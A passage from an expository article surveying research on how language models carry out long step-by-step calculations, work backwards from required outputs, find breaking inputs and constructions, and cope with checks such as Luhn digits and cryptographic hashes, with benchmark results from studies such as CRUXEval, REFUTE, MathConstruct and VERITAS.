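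The chance of success is still a probability raised to the number of steps, but the check's error rate now matters most. Extra attempts make the model less likely to run out of tries, but they don't fix wrong results that the check has already accepted. For a 95% chance of success over 100 steps, fewer than about 1 in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong. A model that checks its work by repeating the same faulty reasoning could easily miss that target.

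Models catch some of their own mistakes. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b direct the calculation of MD5, an old hash function, through 196 calls that depended on one another. In the main experiment, ordinary code did the arithmetic and the model carried four large numbers from call to call. In another, copies of the model did the arithmetic as well. The copies typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² when taking a remainder. They often noticed the error because the result was too large, and a majority vote among three copies removed more errors.

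At 99% accuracy per call, the simple formula predicts that about 14% of runs will succeed. In the main experiment, 62% of the runs that produced a result were correct (21 of 34). Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced a result, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. The success rate fell sharply when the software did not feed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, even though the model was the same.

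Seven of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. A constant chance of error at each step would hardly produce that pattern.

### Predicting what real programs compute

Tests with artificial procedures make steps easy to count. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* instead uses programs that people wrote for other purposes or that implement textbook algorithms. Most of the programs solve difficult programming-contest problems. The benchmark has 400 cases, each with four questions that the model must answer from the code and the input alone.

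In one case, the program reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a few running counts at each character. The short input is 00110, which takes five rounds of the loop, and the program prints 9. The long input repeats 01 until it has 1,002 characters, and the program prints 251,502. Two questions are about these outputs. The other two are about the values of three variables when the program runs on the long input, one halfway through the loop and one just after it ends.

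The researchers tested seven settings from four model families and received 11,151 of the 11,200 planned answers. The percentages below are for completed answers:

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
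| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers compared each model's answers on shorter and longer runs of the same Python programs. In 528 of 2,397 comparisons, the model was right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one. The reverse happened in 147. With reasoning set to high, the counts were 339 and 26. On average, accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer runs, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1.

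The researchers explain why their design can't show that the number of steps accounts for the whole difference. A longer input may also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The researchers did not measure how many pairs followed the same branches, and they ran no control in which only the number of repetitions changed. The questions about variables differ in more ways, since they use modified code and require several values in a fixed format.

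The simple error model fits the results poorly if each round of a program's loop counts as a step. In the example, the long run has about 200 times as many rounds as the short one, so a language model with a 93% chance of completing the short run would complete the long one less than once in a million tries. The lengths vary from case to case, but a score of 77% on the long runs is hard to reconcile with a constant risk in every round. The results on the two questions about variables also fit the error model poorly. Both questions ask for the same variables in the same format, but in the example the later checkpoint comes after twice as many rounds. The error model predicts a drop from 65.5% to 43%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.5%.

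The researchers' analysis of *state load* allows another test. They measured state load by adding up the amount of data a program holds at each observed step, so a long run with many variables has a high state load. If every piece of data at every step carried the same small risk of error, state load would replace n in the formula. The odds of a wrong answer (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one) would be q⁻ⁿ − 1. Doubling n would multiply these odds by q⁻ⁿ + 1, which is always more than 2.

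After adjustment for run length, the largest amount of data held at once, and differences between models and tasks, the measured value was 0.859 (95% interval 0.733 to 1.006), so there was no sign that a higher state load made errors more likely. State load is so closely correlated with run length and peak data that the adjusted figure is hard to interpret by itself. But in a cruder analysis of the largest group of Python programs, without that adjustment, doubling the state load multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.05 to 1.14. For the textbook algorithms, most values lay between 1.28 and 2.06.

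These results count against the idea that a model runs a program as a computer does, with a fixed risk of error at each operation. The formula may still hold for the steps that the model itself writes. A model might notice that the input repeats 01 and find the total with a few lines of algebra instead of a thousand rounds. The programs also differ in difficulty, so pooling them flattens the relationship between length and error.

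*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of the number of steps from the effect of a situation's complexity. Its models followed a list of changes to a situation. In one test, the researchers left out the early changes and started from the more complicated situation those changes would have produced. Accuracy improved, so the situation's complexity alone did not explain the errors in longer lists.

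### How far the limit has moved

In 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured for how many steps models could keep a running total in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a favourable case because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, which is impossible when each result determines the next input.

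Models have become better at multiplication since then. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that its author updated in June 2026, models calculate seven products, five times each. The hardest is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which takes 81 single-digit multiplications by the school method, plus the additions. No model tested in May 2025 got it right. In the update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly. The comparison is imperfect, because the original answer key had a rounded number for the hardest question and the author did not rerun the older models. Five correct answers to one product also don't rule out occasional errors, since a model that gets it right 87% of the time would get all five right about half the time.

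A single product of two nine-digit numbers is now within reach of the strongest models, but no common test measures how much they have improved since 2025. They still fail at longer and less regular calculations. The benchmark of real programs includes 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about this routine correctly, and none of the 60 that asked for the values of variables. In the other six settings, all 120 answers were wrong.

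## Working backwards from a required result

Even a model that made no arithmetic errors would still need a candidate to check. For the mod-97 condition, it could try the numbers from 21 upwards, or it could start from the required result and undo the operations in reverse order:

1. The program adds 6 before it takes the remainder, so x·x must leave a remainder of 42 − 6 = 36.
2. One number whose square leaves 36 is 6. Another is 97 − 6 = 91, because 91 × 91 = 8281 = 85 × 97 + 36. There are no others between 0 and 96. If x·x leaves 36, then 97 divides x·x − 36, which equals (x − 6)(x + 6), and a prime number divides a product only if it divides one of the factors.
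3. The problem also requires x to be greater than 20, which rules out 6 and leaves 91.

With a 60-digit prime in place of 97, the same few lines would still find the answer.

### What it takes to invert a calculation

Working backwards requires an inverse for each operation. Subtracting 6 always undoes adding 6, but undoing the square is easy here only because 36 is the square of a small whole number. If the required remainder were 41, x·x would have to leave 35, which is not a perfect square. The solutions would be 36 and 61. One way to find 36 is to add 97 to 35 repeatedly until reaching a perfect square, which happens at 1296 after 13 additions. Number theory offers much faster methods for large primes.

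When several inputs give the same output, the solver also has to keep every possibility. A model that writes down only 6 in step 2 will reject it in step 3 and may conclude that the problem has no solution. The number of possibilities can depend on details that are easy to miss. For example, because 91 is 7 × 13, four numbers have squares equal to 36 modulo 91: 6, 20, 71 and 85.

Working backwards through several operations produces branches, and some of them can't be continued. Applying the mod-97 rule four times to 91 gives 42, 24, 0 and 6. The value before the final 6 must be 0, and the value before that is either 24 or 73. No number leads to 73, so a solver who kept only that branch would be stuck. The value 24 comes from 42 or 55. In turn, 42 comes from 6 or 91, and 55 comes from 7 or 90. If the starting number has to be greater than 20, both 90 and 91 work.

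That last requirement isn't part of the calculation, so undoing the operations won't reveal it. In a larger program, an input may have to satisfy many such requirements, spread across different functions. A *path condition* is the set of constraints an input must satisfy for the program to follow a particular route through its code. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, tracks all of them automatically, while a language model working in text has to recall each one when it matters.

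### Short functions in both directions

The 800 short Python functions in *CRUXEval* allow a direct comparison of the two directions. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 functions with sample inputs, mostly for handling text and lists. They then selected functions that a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes. They also removed difficult arithmetic by requiring at least one number in any whole-number operation to be 3 or less, which would have excluded the mod-97 condition.

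GPT-4 was the strongest model they tested. These are its success rates with a single attempt:

| GPT-4 | Find an input | Predict the output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67% | 63% |
| With chain of thought | 74.8% | 81.9% |

Writing out steps helped much more with predicting outputs than with finding inputs, so output prediction went from the lower-scoring task to the higher-scoring one. Gu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since predicting an output only requires following the program line by line. The program doesn't supply a similar list of steps for finding an input. Writing out steps didn't help GPT-3.5 or Code Llama 13B find inputs.

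One published failure shows how a model can miss a constraint. A function goes through a text and writes each character followed by its lower-case form, and the required result was "llaallaakk". The second letter of each pair could come from a capital or a small letter, but the first is copied unchanged, so it has to be a small letter in the input. GPT-4 answered "LAK", which returns "LlAaKk". This answer fits only the second letter in each pair, and it is two letters shorter than the correct input, "lalak".

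The other function takes a list of n numbers and adds n − 1 more at the end. The required result had nine numbers, so the input must have been the first five. GPT-4 gave only the first three. It apparently used the fact that the result starts with the input, but did not use the result's length to work out how many numbers the input had.

Functions whose inputs are hard to find also tend to have outputs that are hard to predict. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at finding an input for 65 functions, and all ten attempts at predicting the output for 54. The two groups had 22 functions in common, compared with about 4 if the failures were unrelated. GPT-4 predicted the output correctly at least once for the other 43 functions in the first group, and found an input at least once for the other 32 in the second.

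CRUXEval scores have become harder to interpret since 2024 because developers now train models to predict inputs and outputs, the two tasks it tests. *More* (2026) describes one such training method and uses CRUXEval to track progress on the practised tasks rather than to test general ability. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports a similar case for output prediction. When Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of running Python programs, the model's CRUXEval score for outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on a benchmark of real software repairs stayed at about 18%.

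### Why accepting many answers can make the backward task look easy

GPT-4 sometimes found an input that produced a required output but failed to predict the same function's output for a given input. One CRUXEval function removes any letters "a" from the end of a text and then any letters "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because there is no "a" at the end when the first step runs. GPT-4 predicted "xxxx". But when asked for an input that makes the function return "xxxxaa", it correctly answered "xxxxaae".

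The backward question has infinitely many right answers, since any number of letters "e" after "xxxxaa" would do, whereas the forward question has only one. GPT-4 could get the backward question right by knowing roughly that the function trims the end of a text, without knowing exactly what happens to "xxxxaaee". The more information a function discards, the more inputs share each output. If a function returns only the length of a text, for example, any five-letter word is a valid input for the result 5. How hard it is to find a valid input depends less on how many exist than on their share among the candidates and whether the required result gives any indication of what they look like.

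In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a more extreme version of this difference. They used 445 short Python programs, each with an input that leaves part of the code unused. In the forward task, the model had to name exactly the lines that run on this input. In the backward task, it had to change the input so the program would enter a particular unused branch. Any input that reached the branch counted as correct, whatever the program did afterwards.

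Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, never got the forward task right. With five attempts, it nevertheless reached the required branch in 28% to 43% of programs, depending on where they came from. Stronger models also did much better backwards on PythonSaga, the collection with the most complicated programs:

| Model and source of the programs | Lines that run | Input for the branch | Both | Both, if unrelated |
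|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Grok-4, HumanEval | 78.0% | 85.0% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Grok-4, PythonSaga | 55.3% | 93.6% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, HumanEval | 79.0% | 77.0% | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PythonSaga | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% | 30.0% |

The last column multiplies the two success rates, which gives the share of programs a model would get right in both directions if the two successes were independent. The measured shares are almost identical to these products. Hasanov and colleagues argue that the joint score is a good measure of whether a model understands how a program executes, but if both tasks depended on understanding the particular program, successes should coincide more often than this. More likely, many of the remaining errors are specific to one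 task. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that GPT-5 Mini's errors in the backward task were mostly missing answers or answers in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 4 made more errors of substance, such as confusing two Python functions that split text in slightly different ways.

Models also did better when the researchers removed the original input from the prompt and asked for any input that reaches the branch. GPT-5 Mini's score on the HumanEval programs rose from 77% to 93%. The same inputs counted as correct in both versions, so the wording of a backward task can affect the score as much as the direction does.

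### When only one input is right

In lossless compression, each compressed text comes from exactly one original, so a model working backwards loses the advantage of having many valid answers. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, used four classic compression algorithms and 250 original texts. The simplest, run-length encoding, replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so "aaabb" becomes (a, 3), (b, 2). LZW builds a dictionary of pieces of text that have already appeared. Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes, and arithmetic coding turns the whole text into a single fraction between 0 and 1.

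The researchers tested 15 open models with up to 33 billion parameters. The model had to find the original text either from the compression program, which it would have to run backwards, or from the matching decompression program, which it could run forwards. For QwQ-32B, the strongest of the models, the shares of texts it got right at least once in five attempts were:

| Algorithm | Compress, given the compressor | Recover, given the compressor | Recover, given the decompressor |
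|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Huffman | 0.0% | 11.1% | 7.9% |

QwQ-32B did slightly better without the decompressor than with it. The decompressor should have helped a great deal if the difficulty was working out how to reverse the program. These algorithms are common in textbooks, so the model may have already known how to decompress and failed while carrying out the steps. Only a test with unfamiliar programs could separate difficulty in working out the method from difficulty in carrying it out.

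Which direction is harder depends on the algorithm. To compress a text with Huffman coding, a model has to count the characters, build a tree of codes and apply it. To recover the text, it only has to look up codes in a table that comes with the compressed data. The large gap for arithmetic coding is partly due to the scoring. A predicted fraction counted as correct if it was within about a thousandth of the true one, while the recovered text had to match every character, ignoring capitalization.

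Maveli and colleagues then trained QwQ-32B on worked examples of the programs' steps, using fewer than 100 successful runs per algorithm. For arithmetic coding, compression rose to 78.6% and recovery from the compressor to 23.1%, but Huffman compression stayed at zero. Having the model criticise and revise its own answers helped mostly in the first round. The researchers conclude that models lack a coherent internal picture of these algorithms, but for the harder algorithms this is difficult to distinguish from errors in long calculations.

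### Code from real projects

The functions in CRUXEval are much simpler than the code in most software. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* compares both directions on 500 problems, half of them relatively simple and half complex. The complex problems all come from real projects, where a function may call several others and take an object with many fields. The researchers tested five models, each in two versions, usually with more and with less reasoning. These are the average scores:

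| Problems | Find an input | Predict the output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| Complex | 28.2% | 36.1% |
| All | 46.9% | 54.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best in both directions, scoring 53.2% at finding inputs and 61.4% at predicting outputs. For every model, complexity affected the score much more than direction did. Loops and conditional statements were especially difficult in the backward direction. The problems where models predicted the output correctly also had longer chains of function calls, on average, than those where they found an input.

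The researchers checked each proposed input by running the code on it instead of comparing it with a stored answer. One program takes two numbers, a and b, and returns 80 for the stored input a = 80 and b = 970. Four models proposed a = 54 and b = 3, which also returns 80 because a first loop counts to 54 and a second loop adds 26. Any b above 80 would have worked with a = 80, and it's unclear why all four models chose the less obvious pair. Such alternative solutions were more common for the simple programs than for code from real projects, so having many valid inputs probably helps less with real code.

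The researchers also calculated a partial score, the share of fields in an input or output that a model got right. Models scored higher on finding inputs (69.3%) than on predicting outputs (57.0%). On the complex problems, they got 60.8% of the input fields right but only 28.2% of complete inputs. Many fields are probably easy to fill in, because they have little effect on the result or contain a common default, but one wrong field can make the whole input fail.

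The difference of about seven percentage points between the scores for inputs and outputs can't be attributed to working backwards alone. An input may be an object with a dozen fields when the output is a single number, so a model may have more to get right in the backward task even if reversing the code is no harder. When the prompt left out the blanked-out layout of the object, the average score for inputs on the complex problems fell from 30.1% to 21.2% among the five stronger versions of the models.

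There is no comparable pair of scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on real programs covered only forward evaluation.

### Finding an input that breaks a program

A programmer who suspects that a program is wrong has to find an input for which it gives the wrong result. Even someone who understands every line of the program may not think of one. For example, a program meant to pack a bag with the most valuable items that fit might always take the item with the highest value per kilogram first. If the bag holds 9 kg, the available items could be one that weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three that each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. The program takes the 7 kg item and has no room for any other, so it returns $8. The three 3 kg items would fit exactly and are worth $9 together.

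Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built the benchmark REFUTE from 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to the competition site Codeforces. The model sees the problem and the incorrect program, and has to write a short script that prints an input. The input must obey the rules of the problem, and the incorrect program must give a different result from a correct one. These are the success rates in percent:

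| Model | Estimated share of problems solved | Breaking input found | Found when shown a correct program | Found when allowed to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The difference between the first two columns is striking, but they don't have the same basis. Sinha and colleagues did not have the models solve these problems. They estimated the share from each model's published competition rating r and the rating p of each problem, using the formula

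chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400)).

o3-mini has a rating of 2130, so this gives 50% on a problem with the same rating and 9% on one rated 2530. The average over all the problems is 48.7%.

The researchers also chose incorrect programs that are especially hard to break. They preferred programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another competitor found a fault, followed by those that had passed many. They then removed 58 programs that failed on random inputs a model had generated without seeing the code. If o3-mini had broken all 58, its success rate would still be only about 22%, so this filter explains only part of the gap.

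The last two columns are fairly good evidence that finding the input is difficult in itself, at least for these five models from late 2024 and early 2025. Not knowing the right result doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since showing o3-mini a correct program hardly helped, even though it then only had to find an input on which the two programs differ. Errors in forward evaluation don't seem to be the main obstacle either, since letting the models run code up to ten times made little difference except for DeepSeek-R1.

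Sinha and colleagues got their best result by telling DeepSeek-V3 to write a program that generates many random inputs and letting it compare the results with those of a correct program. It found inputs that broke 15.1% of the incorrect programs this way, although it was one of the weaker models when it had to propose a single input.

Later papers set the same kind of task under different rules. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) requires the model to expose the fault with one input. *CodeHacker* (2026) counts a success if any of a fixed number of attempts makes the program fail. Their success rates are therefore not comparable, and comparing either with REFUTE would also require equally well-tested programs.

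In mathematics too, it matters how thoroughly people have already looked for a fault. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes language models working on a random sample of open conjectures, some of which they refuted with counterexamples. Other language models judged the originality of these counterexamples, classing about 60% of those from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf" and the rest as standard constructions. In a third round, they rated five out of six as nontrivial modifications of known ones. Some counterexamples exploited a mistake in a conjecture's wording, such as a missing condition, and did not refute the claim its author intended.

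The researchers point out that an open conjecture may be one that nobody has seriously tried to settle. By 2026, models could therefore find unpublished counterexamples, but many of these were easy to find once someone looked. Counterexamples in REFUTE tend to be harder to find, because its incorrect programs had typically survived 17 tests.

### Building an object that meets stated conditions

Mathematics competitions often require contestants to construct an object with certain properties. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 121 such problems, each with a verifier. One problem is to fill an n-by-n grid with numbers so that the diagonal contains only zeros and every other number is positive. The grid must also have a rank of at most 3, meaning that every row is a sum of multiples of the same three rows.

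One solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. This is zero on the diagonal, where i = j, and positive everywhere else. It expands to i² − 2ij + j², and each of these three terms is a product of a factor that depends only on the row and a factor that depends only on the column, so the rank is at most 3. The formula works for a grid of any size, and without it a solver faces an enormous number of possible grids, almost all of them wrong.

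Other benchmarks often accept a number or formula as the answer to such a problem. In one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the smallest possible number of "uphill paths" in an n-by-n grid, meaning sequences of neighbouring squares with increasing numbers. The answer is 2n(n − 1) + 1. A model could remember this formula without being able to produce a suitable grid. MathConstruct gives the model the number of paths, 25 for a 4-by-4 grid, and requires it to arrange the numbers from 1 to 16 so that the grid has exactly that many.

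Balunović and colleagues also changed the numbers in the problems, for example the size of the grid, to obtain 455 variants. They report an average over the variants and a stricter score that counts a problem only if the model solves every variant:

| Model | Average over variants | All variants solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 60.5% | 41.3% |
| o1 | 44.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 28.8% | 12.4% |
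| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 0.8% |

A problem has slightly under four variants on average. If o3-mini had a 60.5% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, it would solve every variant of about one problem in six. It solved every variant of two in five, so it often seems to have found a general method. But for many problems it solved only some of the variants, which a person who knows the general method would rarely do.

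Such failures don't necessarily mean that the model lacked the method. The researchers took ten problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking handled reasonably well and made 24 variants of each, from trivially small to impractically large. The model solved nearly all the smallest ones, and its accuracy fell as the required answer got longer. The researchers attribute the decline to errors in writing long answers and calculating with large numbers. Success on a very small variant may not be evidence of ability either, since every 2-by-2 grid has a rank of at most 2 and so satisfies the rank condition automatically.

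In 13% of its errors, QwQ's answer was that no solution exists, although every problem has one. This mistake resembles dropping the second square root in the mod-97 example. Other errors were in formatting rather than mathematics. The grading software could not read many of o3-mini's first answers, and the model's accuracy rose by 15 percentage points after it received feedback on the format. The scores in the table include the effect of this feedback.

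Mistakes in the benchmark also affected the scores. When Balunović and colleagues first published their results, on 126 problems, o3-mini's average was 53.8%. They later dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers for another five, which raised the average to 60.5%. Their September 2025 update also gives an average of 82.0% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. It omits the stricter score, so the update doesn't show how often GPT-5 solves one variant of a problem and fails on another.

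## Why a hash condition gives no direction to the search

A solver can work backwards when the result still contains usable information about the input. In the mod-97 condition, the solver can subtract the 6 and look for a square root, and the text "llaallaakk" contains every letter of the input that produced it. Hash functions turn any input into a short value of fixed length, and their designers usually try to remove such information.

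Checks that look much alike in code can differ enormously in how hard they are to satisfy. A program might check the last digit of a card number, the output of a hastily written scrambling function, or the output of a standard cryptographic hash. In each case, the program computes a short result from some text and compares it with a required value. A check digit takes a minute of arithmetic to satisfy, but no known practical method of satisfying a cryptographic hash check is better than guessing.

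### The last digit of a card number

Payment card numbers end in a check digit that catches typing mistakes. Hans Peter Luhn, a researcher at IBM, devised the rule for it in the 1950s. For the invented number 5280617, it works as follows:

1. Double every second digit, starting with the last. The digits 7, 6, 8 and 5 become 14, 12, 16 and 10.
2. Subtract 9 from every result above 9. This leaves 5, 3, 7 and 1.
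3. Add these to the other digits, which are 1, 0 and 2. The total is 19.
4. Choose the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. Here it is 1, so the full number is 52806171.

The rule is just as easy to use backwards. If a smudge hides the 8, the visible digits contribute 13 to the total, so the hidden digit must contribute 7. Only an 8 does that, since 8 doubled is 16, and 16 − 9 = 7.

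A wrong candidate also shows how to correct it. The number 52806173 has a Luhn total of 22, which is 2 more than a multiple of 10, so lowering the last digit by 2 fixes it. Even a blind guess passes one time in ten. Luhn's rule catches every single wrong digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits, but it protects only against accidental errors. When a model gets a check digit wrong, it has made an arithmetic mistake or skipped a step, and the errors described in the earlier sections are enough to explain the failure.

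### Scrambled results with a pattern behind them

Programmers also write short mixing functions, for example to spread entries evenly over a table. A toy version for lower-case words starts with the number 5. For each letter, it multiplies the current number by 33, adds the letter's place in the alphabet and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The word "cat" gives 71 after the first letter, 16 after the second and 63 at the end.

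The words "bat", "cat" and "dat" give 41, 63 and 85. These results are evenly spaced, though they may look scattered, because moving the first letter one place along the alphabet always adds 22, wrapping around at 97. Moving the last letter one place always adds 1. If the required result is 65, "cat" is therefore a useful near miss. It falls short by 2, so moving the "t" two places along gives a correct answer, "cav".

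Widely used functions of this type, such as djb2 and FNV-1a, work with much larger numbers, and some combine several kinds of operation. They were designed to be fast and to spread their outputs evenly, not to stop anyone from finding an input that produces a given output.

Scattered results are weak evidence that a function is hard to reverse. The mod-97 condition also scatters its results, with the neighbouring candidates 90 and 91 leaving remainders of 55 and 42. But going from x to x + 1 always adds 2x + 1 to the square, and a solver can use that. A home-made mixing function may have a pattern that nobody has looked for. If a model fails to find an input for it, we can't tell whether the model missed a pattern or there wasn't one.

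### What a cryptographic hash adds

Cryptographers design functions such as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 to resist attempts to find patterns. The output is called a *digest*. An MD5 digest has 128 bits, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, rely on two properties of these functions. *Preimage resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find a preimage, an input that produces a given digest, even though anyone can quickly compute the digest of a given input. The *avalanche effect* means that a small change in the input produces a digest that seems unrelated to the old one. MD5 shows this when a single letter becomes a capital:

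| Input | MD5 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592 |
| Hello | 8b1a9953c4611296a827abf8c47804d7 |

The two digests agree in one of their 32 places. Two random digests would agree in two places on average.

Because of the avalanche effect, a solver learns nothing from a failed candidate except that it is wrong. If a candidate differs from the right input by one letter, its digest will match the required one in about two places, as a random input's would, so the solver can't tell that the candidate is close. Another candidate might match the required digest in ten places by luck, but changing one of its letters would produce an unrelated digest and lose those matches.

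No untested candidate is more likely to satisfy a hash condition than any other, unless the solver has other information about the input, such as that it is an English word. This is also true of Bitcoin's puzzle, which accepts any digest below a threshold, because an input whose digest is just above the threshold is no better a starting point than one whose digest is far above it.

Undoing the calculation step by step doesn't work either. The individual steps of MD5 are simple operations, such as adding two numbers or shifting the bits of a number. But each step also uses a piece of the input, so undoing it requires knowing the piece the solver is trying to find. By the end, every part of the digest depends on every part of the input, so the solver can't work out the input one letter at a time, as it can with "llaallaakk".

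A typical MD5 digest has an unlimited number of preimages, because inputs can be of any length and there are only 2^128 possible digests. This doesn't help the search, because only about one candidate in 3 × 10^38 is valid, and what a valid one looks like can't be inferred from the digest.

### Exact calculation only checks guesses

Even a model that never made an arithmetic mistake would therefore fail to satisfy a hash condition. When Pai and Xian had a model direct the calculation of MD5, a complete run took 196 calls and produced one digest. In an exact-input problem, that run would check only one candidate.

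Wu and colleagues built VERITAS, a benchmark for *agents*, which are models that use tools on their own initiative. The agent has a search engine, a way to read web pages, and Python, which can compute MD5 exactly, so poor arithmetic doesn't affect the results. It has to find an item on the web whose name has a given MD5 digest. In the simplest kind of task, it lists all the models Google has published on the sharing site Hugging Face and finds the one whose name has the given digest.

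The researchers chose a hash because ordinary descriptions allow shortcuts. If the task is to find a piano ballad by the singer Jay Chou that came out in 2003 and lasts over four minutes, a search engine can use each of those details. It can't use a hash of the title, so the agent has to collect the candidate songs and hash all their titles.

The researchers left out the simplest tasks and tested nine models on three harder tiers. Medium tasks combine seven separate searches. In Hard tasks, the digest belongs to a detail that the agent first has to look up for each item, such as the identifying code of a change to a software project. Extra Hard tasks combine seven demanding searches, and the agent must put each result into a fixed format before hashing it. These are the shares of tasks that the two strongest models solved at least once in four attempts:

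| Model | Medium | Hard | Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 36.7% | 6.7% |

None of the other seven models exceeded 17.9% in any tier. Python did the hashing, so errors in computing the hashes can't explain these scores. The scores also don't measure an inability to reverse MD5, because no task required it. Once an agent has a complete list, a short loop finds the match almost instantly.

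Most failures probably came from incomplete lists. Wu and colleagues argue that building the list is hard but filtering it takes little work. If the right item is missing, the digests of all the others give no clue to it. In the Extra Hard tasks, an agent that finds the right project and the right code but adds a space between them also gets an unrelated digest, because of the avalanche effect, and can't tell this mistake from having found the wrong project.

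GPT-5 opened about 102 web pages per attempt on Medium tasks but only 28 on Extra Hard ones, which should need at least as much searching, so it may have stopped too early. Its average success rate over single attempts at Extra Hard tasks was also 20.0%, so it solved the same fifth of the tasks every time and repeated attempts did not help.

In Wu and colleagues' results, every model did worst on Extra Hard tasks, but four of the nine, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. This contradicts their report that success fell consistently from tier to tier, as they expected from the growing number of candidates. Success seems to depend on how easily an agent can get at the information as well as how much of it there is.

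### Digests that a model remembers

A model can sometimes give a correct digest without calculating it. The MD5 digest of "hello" is a standard example in tutorials and documentation, so a model may memorize it from its training text. The model may also be able to answer "hello" when it sees the digest, but it would be recalling a pair of strings it had seen together rather than reversing the hash.

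If a model has memorized the MD5 digests of common words, someone who tests only a few of those words might easily think it is computing them. Less familiar inputs are a better test. The avalanche effect makes this test unusually clean, because remembering the digest of "hello" doesn't help with the digest of "hellq", whereas remembering that 12 × 12 = 144 does help with 12 × 13. A model that really computes MD5 should do about as well on random strings as on familiar words of the same length, but one that relies on memory should fail as soon as the words become unfamiliar.

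Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, use this contrast to test whether models can tell which digests they know. Their benchmark, When2Tool, consists of 18 sets of tasks, and the one for hashes is HashEnv. The model can call a tool that takes the name of a hash function and a string and returns the exact digest. Ideally, it would answer from memory when it can and call the tool otherwise. HashEnv has 50 test questions at each of three levels:

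| Level | What the model has to hash | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Well-known short strings, with MD5 or SHA-1 | MD5 of "hello" |
| Medium | Short phrases that it is less likely to have memorised, with MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256 | SHA-1 of "machine learning" |
| Hard | Strings for five mixing functions with altered constants | MURMUR_CUSTOM hash of "xK9mQ2" |

All of these questions give an input and ask for the output, and none asks for a preimage. The levels differ in whether the model has the information it needs, as well as in familiarity. SHA-1 is public, so a model could in principle work out the digest of "machine learning" by hand. The sample question at the hard level names a function but doesn't give its altered constants, so without the tool even flawless arithmetic would not produce the answer. Sun and colleagues go too far in writing that a model "cannot compute hashes for novel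 inputs". Pai and Xian's successful runs show that a model can compute an MD5 hash if it has enough written steps and support from software, although they don't show that it can give the answer directly.

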